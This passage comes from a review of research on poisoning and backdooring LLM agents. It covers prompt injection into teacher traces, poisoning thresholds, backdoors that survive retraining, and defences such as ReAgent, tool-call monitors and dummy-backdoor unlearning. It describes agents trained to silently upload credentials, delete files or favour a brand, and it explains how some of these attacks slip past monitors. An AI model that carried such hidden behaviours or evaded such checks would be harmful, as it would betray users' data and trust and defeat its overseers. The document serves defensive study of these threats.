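The third route, *environment poisoning*, requires no access to the data or the model. Developers now often collect traces by letting a strong "teacher" model browse websites and call tools by itself, and then train a smaller, cheaper model on those traces. An attacker who controls one of the websites or tools can hide an instruction in it, a technique called prompt injection. When the teacher follows the instruction, the resulting trace goes into the training data, and the smaller model learns to behave the same way even after data collection ends.

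The tests used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer-service requests with a set of tools, and in WebArena, it carries out tasks on realistic websites.

### How much poison a newer model needs

For the retail tasks in τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues mixed poisoned traces into about 4,000 clean ones. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned traces, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. Yang and colleagues had seen a much more gradual rise, starting from 37% with only five traces.

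The exact position of this threshold may depend partly on chance. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss, which measures how well the model fits its data, was almost the same in all four, so it did not indicate how well the attack would work.

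The 2024 experiments didn't establish whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned traces or their share of the data. For the model in those 161 runs, it depended on the number. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when they made up 49% of the data, and adding clean examples didn't protect the model. None of the clean examples contained the trigger, though. Clean examples that do contain it may still help, as they seem to have done against Yang and colleagues' wider triggers. The number required varies a lot between set-ups, since 40 traces were enough for a perfect Query-Attack in 2024.

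Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and 99.7% of the time on the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 96.2% on modern reasoning models used as coding agents.

Environment poisoning worked about as well as direct poisoning. Fine-tuning on the teacher's traces raised the rate at which the smaller model followed the hidden instruction from 17% to 100% in τ-Bench and from 41% to 92% in WebArena. The poisoned WebArena traces had passed two automatic quality filters.

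The trigger in these tests was the hidden instruction itself, which training made the model more likely to follow, so the attacks fall between a backdoor and a prompt injection. It's hard to know how much of the increase came from the poisoned traces, because the comparison model had no agent training and completed less than 1% of the WebArena tasks. Fine-tuning on clean traces would also have made the model better at calling tools, and perhaps more likely to follow instructions it should ignore.

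### Why more training didn't help

A developer who looked only at task success would probably have been pleased with the backdoored agents. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 23% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning and 35% after fine-tuning on data with 200 poisoned traces. It completed 42% after fine-tuning on clean data, so the backdoor may have lowered the success rate, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

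Whether a backdoored agent can still complete its task depends on the planted behaviour. An agent that leaks data makes one extra call and can then carry on. When Boisvert and colleagues instead trained a web agent to go to the attacker's site, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which users would quickly notice.

Wang and colleagues' backdoors had survived lightweight fine-tuning on clean traces. Boisvert and colleagues tried full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's parameters. In WebArena, they retrained the backdoored model on a clean version of the poisoned dataset, and the attack still succeeded every time. In τ-Bench, it still succeeded more than 90% of the time after retraining on up to 5,000 clean examples. The WebArena result is stronger evidence that the backdoors persist, because the τ-Bench retraining used only a tenth of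 the learning rate that had planted the backdoor, so each training step moved the parameters less.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward reinforces what worked, was no better at removing the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a poisoned agent for completing 200 clean retail tasks. After three passes, its task success rate had risen from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training did not discourage the attack because the trigger never appeared during practice. Even if it had, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task would have received the full reward.

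### What guardrail models caught

Another option is to screen the traces before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on the poisoned data with four guardrail models, which are language models used to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces on either benchmark. The one with the highest detection rate also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service traces, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers.

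These models judge each step more or less by itself. Sending customer data somewhere looks normal for a customer-service agent, and the step is wrong only because nobody asked for it.

The one exception was a guardrail model called AprielGuard, which caught 69% of the WebArena traces that came from environment poisoning, with no false alarms. Those traces contain the attacker's instruction in plain text, which makes them much easier to detect. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the remaining traces, more than 370 of them, would still be enough to plant a backdoor. This is less clear than they suggest, because they didn't train a model on the filtered data. In their direct-poisoning tests on the same benchmark, 225 poisoned examples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 gave 99% success. If the threshold is as sharp as it looks, a filter that misses almost a third of the poisoned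 traces could still defeat a smaller attack.

They also tried a method that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model's parameters. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The developer has to supply examples of normal activity for this method, and the ones used in this test were too different from the agent's real work.

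### Comparing what an agent thinks, does and was asked to do

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that there are still few defences designed for agents. Defences taken from other language models have mostly worked poorly, including DAN in the 2024 paper and the probability-based signals that *BackdoorAgent* examined.

One of the few exceptions is ReAgent, a defense that Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) present in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*. While the agent works, ReAgent checks each thought against the action that follows. For example, it raises an alarm if the thought is about listing the files in a directory but the action deletes them. When the task is over, ReAgent has the model infer the user's request from the thoughts alone, then compares the result with the real request. The agent's own model makes both comparisons and explains its verdict,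 so the defender needs no second model and no further training.

If a backdoor changes only the agent's actions, they won't match its unaltered thoughts. If the attacker also changes the thoughts to match, the planted goal appears in them, and the rebuilt request will contain something the user never asked for.

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of backdoor on file management, databases and shopping. The shopping backdoor was the familiar preference for Adidas sneakers. In their results, the attack success rate counts only the attacks that ReAgent missed:

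| Shopping agent | Backdoor in thoughts and actions: attack success | False positives | Backdoor in actions only: attack success | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 17% | 10% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 24% | 21% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 16% | 48% | 22% |

Three older defences left the attack success rate at 82% or more on the same shopping tasks, so ReAgent is a big improvement, but its false positives are a serious problem. If 1% of 10,000 shopping requests contained the trigger, ReAgent would catch 88 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,680 honest purchases, based on the figures in the top left of the table. Only one alarm in 20 would be real. The false positive rate was lower on file and database tasks, between 3% and 10%.

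ReAgent rebuilds the request only after the task is over, so it can report that an agent has deleted a table but can't prevent the deletion. The model that checks the agent is also the one the attacker trained. Li and colleagues assume it can still analyse its own behaviour honestly, but they didn't test an attacker who had also trained it to approve the planted behaviour.

### Backdoors that fit the request

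Li and colleagues admit that ReAgent struggles when the malicious action fits the user's request, as with the Adidas backdoor. Yet in the table, ReAgent caught between 52% and 90% of those attacks. It can catch them because "Adidas" appears in the rebuilt request but not in the real one. But an agent without the backdoor that picks Adidas on its merits will also mention the brand in its thoughts, which may partly explain why shopping had the most false positives.

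A Thought-Attack is probably even harder to detect. For example, the agent that always uses the attacker's translation tool thinks that it should translate the text with that tool, and then does so. The thought matches the action, and the rebuilt request is to translate the text, which is what the user wanted. Since neither comparison shows a mismatch, it is hard to see how Li and colleagues' method could catch this attack, though they didn't test it.

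The prospects are better when the agent makes an extra call instead of choosing a different tool. Pallakonda and colleagues built agents that do the requested work correctly but, once the date reaches a chosen year, also upload the user's credentials without ever mentioning it. The unmodified model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time when shown the same call in its history, so the silence came from the training. The researchers did not have to reward the silence. They inserted the upload into ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged, and the model learned to reply as if nothing had happened.

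A monitor that inspects the tool calls instead of the replies did catch these agents. A small classifier first sorts the calls by how dangerous they look. A language model then reads the conversation around the calls that look most dangerous and decides whether the request justifies them. The monitor flagged every upload and 1.73% of the legitimate calls. However, every upload in the test was the same command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would handle varied attacks.

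Pallakonda and colleagues also exposed the backdoor without knowing the trigger. When they made the model's word choices more random, it produced the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. A clean model never produced it in 12,000 tries. They recognised the upload because they already knew what to look for, which a real defender wouldn't.

Both methods rely on the agent making a call that the task doesn't justify. Calling a translation tool during a translation task is justified, so both methods would allow it.

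### Removing a backdoor by planting another

A developer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests one way to do this. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

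They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with backdoors that made it delete files, send out data or transfer money. In 15 experiments, the model didn't learn the second backdoor. In the other 100, planting it was enough to erase the original 56 times. The original survived intact 15 times and in part 10 times. In the remaining 19, the model still recognised the old trigger but no longer did what the attacker wanted. In some of these cases it carried out the second backdoor's behaviour instead, so a defender would be wise to make that behaviour harmless.

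The unlearning step then removed almost all of the remaining backdoors. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when Huang and colleagues trained the model to carry on with the task as if there were no trigger, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse. These runs may slightly overstate how well the method works, because they included a disproportionate number of backdoors that the first step had already weakened or erased.

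Clean fine-tuning fails because clean traces don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict what the model learned about it. Unlearning trains the model to behave normally when it sees a trigger, though not the attacker's. If the model handles different triggers in similar ways, this training may carry over to the attacker's trigger.

Huang and colleagues didn't run clean fine-tuning on the same backdoored models, so their experiments can't rule out that any further training of the same intensity would have worked. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) included that control, but tested models that continue a text rather than agents. Training on clean text left the backdoors intact, while unlearning one backdoor often suppressed others. This worked best when removing either backdoor changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. It mostly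 failed on backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence. All the triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same two steps, also for language models in general.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, the defender's first step erased only 36% of them, although unlearning still removed 19 of 21 in a follow-up test. The source of the poisoned traces also affected removal. When Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first step and planted them again with traces from a different teacher model, four were erased. An attacker could presumably try different teachers too, to find traces that produce lasting backdoors.

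The results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one family of simulated tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained the model to announce that it had detected a trigger before it misbehaved. This let them measure recognition separately from the harmful action, but a real attacker would leave the announcement out. Triggers of the same type, such as two languages, shared an announcement. When the attacker's and the defender's triggers were of the same type, the original backdoor never survived the first step intact. The shared announcement may have given the defender's training something to overwrite that a real backdoor wouldn't have.
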